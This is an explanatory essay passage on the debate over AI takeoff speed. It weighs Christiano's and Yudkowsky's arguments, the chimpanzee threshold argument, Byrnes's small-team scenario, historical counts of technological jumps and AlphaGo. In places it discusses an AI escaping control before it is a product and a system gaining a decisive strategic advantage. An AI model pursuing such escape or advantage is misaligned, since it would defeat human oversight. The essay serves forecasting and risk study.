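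Yudkowsky's last general objection was to the structure of Christiano's essay. He thought it read like a "filibuster", in which Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, found each argument for a jump inconclusive, and returned to that default without arguing for it. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would think of an essay that instead assumed a fast takeoff and found holes in every argument for a slow one.

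This is a fair criticism of the essay, because showing that ten arguments for a jump are weak does not show that progress will be smooth. Christiano later argued for smooth progress more directly, in a reply to another critic. He said that many people will work on any goal that is obviously very valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual on most measures. So he thinks anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain why.

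### Where a field begins and ends

The critic he was answering had asked how anyone decides what counts as a field. Very few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight, if balloons and airships count. A startup may beat a giant software company because nobody else was working on its particular problem, even though software as a whole was crowded. If a small group invented some "Technology X" and built transformative AI with it, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that the model had been right, because AI was crowded but Technology X was not. The model would then fit any outcome, because its defenders could choose the field's boundary after the event.

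Christiano replied by drawing the boundary around tasks people care about rather than techniques. He would be surprised if a little-known technology rapidly overtook the best existing method for such a task, even one as broad as making money. He said this sometimes happens but accounts for a small share of progress.

He also wrote that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes a lot of work to catch up. In a small area, nobody may pay attention until it has overtaken the old approach. In a big area, people notice earlier, and well before the new approach is ahead they are spending a significant fraction of what they spend on the old one. His examples were solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning.

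Suppose the old approach improves by 20 per cent a year, while the new one starts at a tenth of its performance and doubles every year. The new one gains on the old by a factor of 1.67 a year and overtakes it after about four and a half years, which anyone who plots both trends can predict. Performance on the task does not jump at that point, but its growth rate rises from 20 to 100 per cent a year. A forecaster who had followed only the old approach would badly underestimate performance in the years that follow.

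The critic accepted much of this but focused on the gap between a working prototype and a product. A new technology goes from an idea to a demonstration, then beats the old methods in the laboratory, and finally becomes a product. Companies need a product with a usable interface and regulators' approval before the technology can affect the economy much, but an AI that has escaped control needs neither. Making the AI safe is part of turning a prototype into a product, so the most dangerous period could come before there is anything to sell. The critic also thought that a small team with a promising result would soon attract huge resources and grow, but that this would not let anyone predict the breakthrough ten years ahead.

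Christiano's own expectations were not far from this. He thought AI might well look fairly different within twenty years, though probably not within five. He admitted that outsiders can see a jump where insiders saw steady progress, for example when a private project puts in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. But he believed such surprises were quickly becoming rarer.

The day after his live debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky made a related objection based on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators have to believe in *secrets*, discoverable truths that few people know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument rules out any such secret about how to build AGI, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the approach that works before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Yet inventors have often made breakthroughs away from where most people in their field were working.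 The Wright brothers, for example, spent a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on transport. Yudkowsky could imagine AGI arriving by a route that everyone already knew to be profitable, but he wanted to hear how Christiano knew it would.

The best-known scenario for a fast takeoff depends on such a secret. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Byrnes thinks a much more powerful approach to AI than today's may exist, and he considers the objection that somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook something simple, but nobody was spending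 billions of dollars a year looking for them, as companies are for better AI.

The critic who raised the boundary problem also doubted that economic history could settle the matter. If the laws of physics allowed the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to destroy the world by creating a black hole, it would be strange to reassure people by pointing out that it costs only a small fraction of world output, when they would want to know about the physics. Christiano replied that his forecast was about performance, not risk. The comparison would be closer if AI were dangerous for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. But customers and governments will pay for the abilities that worry people most, such as research, persuasion and hacking, so spending is some evidence of how suddenly those abilities are likely to appear.

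### Which premise carries the weight

Hardly anyone denies that a slightly worse AI will come first, and Yudkowsky grants it repeatedly. If "slightly worse" describes the design, this is almost certainly true, but the premise about impact is very doubtful, because a design with one part missing may do almost nothing. If "slightly worse" describes what the AI can accomplish, the premise about impact is almost obvious, but it is doubtful that such an AI will exist well before the better one. Christiano clearly means the second reading, as his example of an AI that could improve itself in a month shows.

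Both readings depend on the claim that an AI with nearly the same impact will exist early enough for people to use it. Crowded fields and the search for profit make it likely that the best system in the world will have a close rival or predecessor on tasks that people pay for. This is strong reason to doubt that an obscure project will overtake everyone overnight. The support for a gap of several years is much weaker. The investment argument supports six months at a time, and the rest depends on how fast AI is improving when these systems appear. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slightly worse system could come first by only a few months.

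## Whether general intelligence appears at a threshold

Humans are the best-known counterexample to Christiano's premise that an AI slightly worse than the best one would matter nearly as much. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but humans have built cities and gone to the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. If AI follows the same pattern, it will be nearly useless and change little until it enters the human range. Christiano called this the best argument for a fast takeoff.

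### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restate the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no extra part for engineering. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, and they evolved to that size in small steps.

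Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect and return to the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads to 0.99 more on average, almost none are left after a thousand rounds. If each leads to 1.01 more, their number grows about 21,000-fold. Adding a little uranium raises the average smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing how the atoms behave.

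AI developers can triple the size of a system far faster than evolution could. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, which is more than six triplings in about four years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one more tripling might be enough, or AI might need a new design and a decade of research, and that nobody can tell which. No single tripling so far has turned a useless system into one that could transform the world. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only weak evidence because parameters are not neurons.

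Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for whatever helped an individual animal leave descendants, not for usefulness. It could not favour skills for benefits that would arrive many generations later, and an animal that passes on what it knows helps its group much more than itself. Fitness could therefore improve smoothly while engineering ability, which evolution was not selecting for, rose rapidly.

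A commenter on the debate gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's algebra improves suddenly, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics until then.

AI developers select for usefulness directly, so Christiano expects AI's counterpart to the chimpanzee to be very different from a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage if someone had introduced it in 2018.

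### How far one case can shift the odds

Christiano added a Bayesian remark, that the prior probability of his explanation limits how far the human case should change anyone's mind about intelligence. Let S be the claim that intelligence is special, so that usefulness leaps even when developers are selecting for it. Let N be the claim that intelligence behaves like other technologies. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of S against N by

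P(human jump given S) / P(human jump given N).

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1. Suppose that Christiano's explanation has a probability of 0.5 if N is true, and that it fully predicts the human jump. The denominator is then at least 0.5, so the fraction is at most 2. Someone who started by giving S a probability of 1/5 (odds of 1 to 4) can raise it to at most 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2).

If the explanation has probability p, the odds of S can be multiplied by at most 1/p. A reader who gives the explanation a 10 per cent chance could multiply the odds by as much as ten, which would leave them about 71 per cent confident in S.

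The calculation is right, but it generously assumes that Christiano's explanation "fully predicts" the human jump. The explanation shows how usefulness could jump while evolution was selecting for something else, but not that a jump was likely, and most animal lineages never had one. If the explanation gave the human jump a probability of only 0.2, the limit in the first example would rise from 2 to 10. On the other hand, S would not make the human jump certain either, so the actual update could be well below the limit. The calculation also covers only the fact that a jump happened, whereas Yudkowsky's rejoinder is about how it happened.

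### Small changes and wide generality

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors had to master. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other humans, and those same brains turned out to be capable of mastering these subjects too.

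Selection also adds a few genes at a time, in this case to an animal whose existing genes had been selected for solving chimpanzee problems. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind's design can sometimes make it capable in many more subjects at once. This would be a fact about possible minds, whatever evolution was selecting for.

He allowed that AI could take a different path through *gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. Gradient descent can absorb shallow patterns much faster than evolution can encode them in genes. This is how GPT-3 learned to handle many kinds of text and DeepMind's MuZero learned many Atari games, although Yudkowsky thought neither was as deeply general as a chimpanzee.

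Christiano's forecast will come true only if such shallow systems get past regulators, spread through the economy and double its output before anyone finds the deeper kind. Yudkowsky called this asking for "a specific miracle".

He is right that small changes to a design can have enormous effects, since evolution found a place where they did. But it doesn't follow that AI developers will have nothing useful when they reach such a place. Our ancestors had stone tools when they got there, whereas a company would probably already be selling capable software. Even if the gain in generality were just as large, the jump in usefulness would be smaller because it would start from a higher level. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about timing, since the deeper kind of AI could arrive before the shallow kind has had four years to spread.

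### Ngo on culture

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply by focusing on the ability to accumulate culture, because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have already found out. He thought the reply depends on two claims being true. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, which he gave a probability of 50 per cent. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable, which he gave 30 per cent.

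Chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but very little language, imitation or teaching. Ngo considered three explanations, with rough probabilities that each is the most important:

- Culture is not much use until other abilities are already strong (40 per cent).
- Evolution neglected it, because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker (45 per cent).
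- Cultural skills are very complex, and could only develop once other abilities were in place (15 per cent).

Only evolutionary neglect fits Christiano's reply well. If culture is useless below some level of ability, a leap would have occurred even if evolution had selected for culture directly. Ngo cited work suggesting that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average 1/(1 − p) links, counting the one that fails. The average is 10 links at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

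A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is simpler than building a house, so a species that slowly got better at copying would acquire skills one after another, and the total might grow quite smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but thought copying accuracy would matter more where some skills depend on others.

He also proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, selecting those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. The commenter expected this to go much more smoothly than human evolution did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

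His doubts about developers are a more serious problem for Christiano's argument. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*, so people can overlook something important for a long time. If an insight becomes more valuable as computers improve, finding it late makes the jump in capability bigger.

Developers also don't design a neural network in detail. They choose a training task, and an optimiser adjusts the network to perform it better. When they cannot specify the ability they want, they may train on something easy to measure and hope that the ability appears, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. In that case they select for usefulness not much more directly than evolution did.

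This is probably the best objection to Christiano's reply, because it attacks the contrast on which the reply depends. The commenter answered that developers still judge finished systems by their usefulness, even if the developers are clumsy at improving them. That is a good reason to expect the industry as a whole to move towards usefulness. It gives less reason to rule out a surprise within a single training run, because nobody has judged the result yet.

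Another reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, got 15 per cent, and asked why he wasn't 85 per cent sure that Christiano was wrong. Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. He explained that a dispute so many steps removed from the original question leaves out most of the relevant considerations. That seems right, because the chimpanzee argument can be inconclusive even if a reply to it fails.

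### Average people and von Neumann

One reader of Christiano's essay compared humans with each other rather than with chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better at technical work than the average person. Christiano thought his reply still applied, but with less force, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

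He then tried an analogy with running. In one half-marathon, the standard deviation of finishing times was more than 10 per cent. He represented the gap between an ordinary person and von Neumann as four standard deviations, so he compared it to making a car 50 per cent faster. The land speed record took about eight years to improve that much. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, AI would go from an ordinary person's ability to von Neumann's in about ten months.

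Christiano had expected the record to move more slowly, and admitted that he liked the analogy less once it seemed to undermine his point. The analogy is loose, but a technology could improve at a steady rate and still cross most of the human range in less than a year.

### Missing insights, universality and clicks

Several other arguments for a jump are based on the claim that AI lacks one particular thing. The simplest is that researchers are missing a key insight, and Christiano asks why anyone should think so. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It*, suggest that the missing thing could be long-term memory or continuous learning. AI might be worse at these than early humans were, and fixing them might be enough to produce general intelligence.

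The brain's evolution is some evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on a single decisive piece. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the parts of the brain's methods must mostly have been useful as they appeared. One commenter replied that a person copying a finished steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a fair worry about reverse-engineering the brain, but most AI developers improve systems that already work.

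A *universality threshold* is the point at which a system can learn anything, given enough time. Computers have a similar threshold. A simple machine with enough memory can run any program that a supercomputer can, and better hardware only runs the program faster. A participant in a related discussion argued that human language, unlike chimpanzee communication, is universal in the same way.

Christiano expects AI to cross this threshold long before it transforms the world. In 2018 he believed that researchers could already build universal learners but didn't try because the systems would be extremely slow and no better at practical tasks. The history of computers supports this view, since machines that could in principle run any program existed for decades before they changed most people's work.

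Others appeal to the experience of a subject suddenly making sense. One reader thought Christiano lacked an intuition for things "clicking". But an AI's understanding presumably includes many thousands of ideas, and if each clicks at a different time, its overall understanding will grow fairly smoothly. A large jump would need one idea that unlocks most of the others, so this objection reduces to the argument about a missing insight.

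A more concrete possibility is that a fast algorithm replaces a very slow one, as in the earlier sorting example. The reader who suggested this thought such improvements were more common among the many problems that hardly anyone studies. AI as a whole is no longer obscure, though some part of it could be.

### Byrnes and a brain-like paradigm

Byrnes bases his small-team scenario on the most developed recent version of the missing-insight argument. He believes the human brain contains a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack and will never acquire. The cortex, which he considers the source of most human intelligence, has about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into some 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with that same brain design, unmodified. Nobody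 knows how it works, so Byrnes thinks a much better learning method remains to be found.

He expects the new method to need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card to train a human-level AI from scratch. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take at most about 30 person-years of research, over a period of between zero and two calendar years. This progress would not depend on AI improving itself, although self-improvement could make it even faster.

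Byrnes thinks the gap is so short partly because few people will pay attention to a new method until it can do things that language models can't, and by then it will be almost complete. Language models get most of their power from imitating human writing, which he expects to keep them near the human level. The new method would work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games from scratch, so he sees no reason it would stop there. He argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive AI but delay superintelligence for years.

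The most detailed answer in the comments on his post came from a critic who argued that the bottleneck is efficiency. Early versions of the new method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. Developers would run these versions on the huge computing clusters built for language models, and would probably combine them with those models. AI that could automate much of AI research would then appear more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic added that modern language models took years of work to develop, even though their core can be explained in about 30 pages.

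The two also disagreed about what Go shows. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a relative of AlphaZero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But Go programs in general had taken many years to get through the range of human skill. The critic estimated that going from skilled to far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

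Byrnes was not persuaded, because he thought mixing in imitation would hold the new method back and its early versions would do nothing language models couldn't already do. He compared language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo and its successors overtook. The critic pointed out that this comparison implies language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new method arrives.

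That is a serious problem for the scenario in which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. As language models improve, an unfinished rival is less likely to look impressive, but the models will also have changed the world more by the time a rival succeeds. Byrnes avoids the problem by assuming that language models will stall. He did not argue for this in his post, and expected events to settle it quite soon. He guessed that the new method was 5 to 25 years away, so language models could improve enough to disprove his assumption well before it arrives.

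### Language models as evidence

Language models are general but uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "strange intelligence" for a mind that combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. They reject the linear model of intelligence, in which AI climbs a single scale. If they are right, there may be no chimpanzee stage for AI to pass through, because a program that can draft a contract but loses track of a long project can't usefully be ranked above or below a chimpanzee.

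Language models mostly support Christiano's view. They are general enough for many jobs but still far from able to take over the world, which makes them the kind of intermediate system that the chimpanzee comparison leaves out. They support Ngo in one respect, because many of their abilities first appeared as side effects of learning to predict text. But companies noticed those abilities, sold them and trained for them directly, which is what Christiano expected developers to do.

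Yudkowsky and Soares weaken the comparison further in If Anyone Builds It by conceding that language and science need not act as thresholds for AI. These may have been the great turning points for humans, they say, but AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. If culture explains most of the human leap, then language models have already received much of the benefit by training on what people wrote down. Any remaining leap would need some other cause, and nobody knows what that is.

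A threshold could still come from a weakness that limits many abilities at once. Suppose a project has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 8 per cent of such projects. At 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 95 per cent. Projects vary in length, so the short ones would become profitable first, and change across the whole economy would be more gradual. But if poor memory were the main cause of mistakes in nearly all long projects, a single fix could make AI much better at all of them within months.

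## How often past technologies jumped

Nobody has found a way to tell in advance whether general intelligence has a threshold, so both sides also look at how other technologies improved. If large jumps are rare across technologies, a large jump in AI is unlikely too, unless somebody gives a specific reason why AI should differ. Christiano relies on this *base-rate argument* whenever he asks for such a reason. The argument depends on how common jumps are, and the people who have counted them disagree.

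### The AI Impacts count

The largest count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until April 2020. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and completed 21 case studies, from cotton gins to chess programs. For each one they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and looked for historical records, which gave them 38 trends in all.

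They then decided whether each trend had been rising in a straight line or exponentially, and compared every new record with the old trend:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, AI Impacts did the same calculation with growth rates. It called a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall plainly outside it.

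| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

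Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained jumps, but the researchers had gone looking for jumps, so AI Impacts treats this share as something like an upper limit for technology in general. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

She also estimated that an average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, but that such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress made. The yearly rate is reassuringly low mainly because many of the trends cover long periods of little progress. The second figure is much less reassuring, and it is probably the better guide for AI, which is improving quickly.

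### Nuclear weapons and the telegraph

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Explosive strength had doubled twice in a thousand years, and then it doubled 11 times at once. At the earlier rate of doubling, that jump would have taken more than 5,000 years, or about 7,000 using the fuller data in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Extending the earlier progress in a straight line instead gives three million years from the same round figures. The number of years therefore means little here, but the jump is enormous however it is measured.

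Nuclear weapons don't appear to have brought a similar jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it equalled, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts had no long series of prices and its TNT figure excludes the cost of the rest of the bomb.

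AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most, which is much the same reason Christiano gives for smooth progress in crowded fields. But a few years before the bomb, hardly any physicists thought it was possible, so nobody had been searching. Cost per ton of TNT also isn't obviously what a general cares about most. The bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city because of its explosive power per unit of weight.

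AI Impacts also attributes the size of this jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction. This matters for Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear pile, because crossing a threshold produces a huge leap only if it gives access to something far more powerful.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a clearer example of a jump that depends on the measure. Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable's improvement at 2,085 years of progress for a message of 140 characters. The jump disappears for long messages, because the cable needed about 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that rate a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed within weeks, and its replacement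 came eight years later. The total capacity of transatlantic cables, which AI Impacts tracked from 1956, grew quite smoothly.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, which fits the record of British warships better.

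Some of the jumps came when a technology crossed a foreseeable threshold. Aeroplanes were gaining speed much more quickly than ships, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, the record reflected more than a decade of gains in speed all at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast as by the best liner. A forecaster could have predicted this by plotting the range and speed of aircraft, but not by plotting ocean crossings alone.

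Most of the jumps were in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This supports Christiano, since a feature is often something that few people are trying to maximise. For example, Brunel built the *Great Eastern* far larger than its trade required, and it lost money for years.

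### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

The base rate matters less if AI has some property that makes jumps likely. In its 2018 catalogue of such properties, AI Impacts gave a verdict on each:

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far surpass other apes with only somewhat larger brains | Evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at | Weak, but further research could strengthen it |
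| AI will help to improve AI | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world | The reply holds, unless good models predict very fast growth |
| Intelligence may be one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| Developers can copy an AGI many times at once | Each copy replaces software that is only slightly worse | Rests on a confusion |
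| Finding and training an AGI takes far more compute than running it | The same reply applies | Weak, though a better version may exist |
| The first AGI may start at a high level | Any important new ability would improve on something people already measure | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero may have been a jump in playing many games | A single case would not reveal much | Not investigated |
| AI that equals people at everything will surpass them at some things | People can use AI for separate skills before then | Answered |
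| A small technical gain may bring a huge payoff | Developers will spend more to reach it | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | People's abilities vary, and so do tasks | Weak |

The least familiar reply is about payoffs. Suppose a gun is worth a hundred times more if its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second than if they travel just under. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed jumps, but buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. This argument works only if everyone knows where the threshold is beforehand. Yudkowsky worries about the case where developers discover it by crossing it.

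Several of the replies also depend on jumps being rare. When AI Impacts wrote them, it had verified about five jumps and called the base rate "extremely low". Its page still gave the count as about five after an update in May 2020, a month after Grace had reported ten large, robust jumps and dozens of smaller or less certain ones. The replies about copying and separate skills are strong whatever the rate is. But the reply that "people have invented many simple things" is weaker, because a third of the trends in the group's own study jumped, even if those trends were hand-picked.

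### A sample of fifty technologies

Counting only suspected jumps can't show how often technologies jump in general. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere therefore took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, assuming its editors had not had jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24 per cent for big jumps.

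That is far above "extremely low", but Sempere used a looser standard than AI Impacts. He guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of his 12 as large and robust, which is four of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent. Someone from the AI Impacts project replied that the two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. If the same share of all 12 held up, about five of the 50 would qualify. Sempere's random-looking sample therefore gives a rate of about 10 per cent on the stricter standard. As one would expect, this is well below the 32 per cent that AI Impacts found among technologies it already suspected of jumping.

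Sempere thought the stricter standard excluded real jumps for lack of good data. His example was the printing press. AI Impacts measured a jump in the number of books at about the time the press appeared, but didn't call the jump robust because the earlier data were too noisy. The effect on growth was clearer, with the doubling time for book production falling from 104 years to 43.

The choice of measure causes more disagreement. Sempere counted aviation as a big jump because of the Wright brothers. AI Impacts looked at airspeed records from 1903 onwards and found only one jump, in 1956, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. It excluded cases where a measure rises from zero, because every new invention does that. Sempere also listed the transistor as a possible big jump, since one new type eventually made much smaller circuits possible. A critic replied that calculations per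 dollar kept rising at much the same rate when that type appeared in 1959.

In a later discussion, Sempere objected that his rate of 24 per cent was much higher than the 5 per cent that others were giving for a jump in AI. One of them replied that the 24 per cent covers the whole history of a technology, while the 5 per cent was for a jump at one particular point, around human-level AI. This seems right, and Sempere's own figures support it. He tentatively raised his estimate for AI to a 30 per cent chance that it ever has a large, robust jump, with about a 2 per cent chance each year if it is the kind of technology that does. That comes to about 5 per cent over any given decade.

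### How far AlphaGo jumped

The best-known candidate for a jump in AI is AlphaGo. When it beat the European champion five games to nil, Yudkowsky wrote that computer Go had moved at least a decade ahead of its trend. He later stressed that this had taken very little new technology, and *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes that passage as his case for a sudden takeoff. The president of the British Go Association also called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength".

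However, AlphaGo had far more resources than its predecessors. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots earlier games against people and notes that the hardware varied enormously. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that comparing AlphaGo with an older program such as CrazyStone mixes the record of small teams using little compute with that of a large team using a great deal. He thought AlphaGo might have been a few years early, but that a forecaster who knew about the new money and hardware should have expected some improvement on the old trend.

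Hardware can't explain all of AlphaGo's progress. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reports that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The developers needed better algorithms to improve faster than that. But the growth looks linear partly because of how Elo is defined. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

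Christiano thought that a big laboratory had replaced hobbyists and gained a few years, which is close to Brundage's reading. In September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump, and asked whether he would expect neural networks to produce a noticeable jump in chess. AI Impacts had found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. That is good evidence that progress in a popular game can be smooth, though the series ends just as neural networks were starting to change computer chess.

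Yudkowsky and Christiano may both be right about AlphaGo. A few new ideas and a lot of money can together break a trend that neither would have broken alone. The implications for AGI depend on whether anyone could still surprise the field by spending more. In a discussion of Sempere's sample, one commenter estimated that a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020. At the rate AI projects were then growing, that would put it slightly under four years ahead of the trend. Go had been a neglected field by comparison, so AlphaGo is weak evidence that a rich laboratory could break the trend in AI as a whole.

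### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, separated two claims that the classic scenario combines. *Sudden emergence* means that AGI appears abruptly, with nothing nearly as capable before it. *Explosive aftermath* means that progress becomes extremely fast once AGI exists. Either could happen without the other, and the same is true of a jump in capability and a short takeoff.

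Counts of past jumps are mostly evidence about sudden emergence, but Grace also noticed a pattern in what follows a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

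The faster progress need not last. The Egyptians went from a pyramid of 62.5 metres to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### Which technologies resemble AI?

Applying these numbers to AI assumes that AI belongs in the same class as ships, bridges and bombs. Someone who thinks AGI will be an ordinary product of a crowded industry will compare it with chess programs or telecommunications, where there were hardly any jumps, while someone who thinks it will open up an entirely new kind of ability will compare it with nuclear energy or the evolution of humans, where the jumps were huge. We can't tell from the historical record which comparison is right, because that depends on what intelligence is and how people will build it. People who disagree about thresholds will therefore also disagree about which examples to use.

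It is also unclear how many trends to count. Another commenter on Sempere's sample pointed out that AI has no single measure that matters, and that a jump in any strategically important ability, such as persuasion or programming, could be enough. A low rate of jumps for each measure therefore doesn't guarantee a low overall risk. At Grace's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, one trend has about a 1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in a decade, while twenty independent trends would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. This is only an illustration, because AI abilities are not independent and most jumps would be harmless.

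Another commenter doubted that the exercise was useful, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. The Aztecs had seen none of the steps that European shipbuilders saw. If AI companies keep their best systems to themselves, governments could likewise see a sudden jump even though progress inside the companies is gradual.

Sempere acknowledged that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. People made all the improvements in both his sample and the AI Impacts study, so neither is strong evidence of how fast a technology can improve once it does much of the work itself.

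## Self-improvement as a feedback loop

AI already does some of the research that improves AI, whereas ships and telegraph cables never helped to design their successors. Many people expect a fast takeoff mainly because of this feedback. Christiano expects the feedback too, but he argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. That claim gives only the order of events, and Yudkowsky pointed out in September 2021 that the mediocre AI might come first by a month, or by an hour. Christiano replied with an argument about how long the gap should be.

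### Why about a year and not weeks

The argument concerns the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do. Until then, people make most of the improvements, so AI gets better at roughly the rate people can manage. If its usefulness doubles about once a year during that period, it should still be doubling about once a year at the crossover. Christiano asked why it would instead be doubling every ten seconds when it overtook people, since that speedup would have to happen while human researchers were still doing most of the work.

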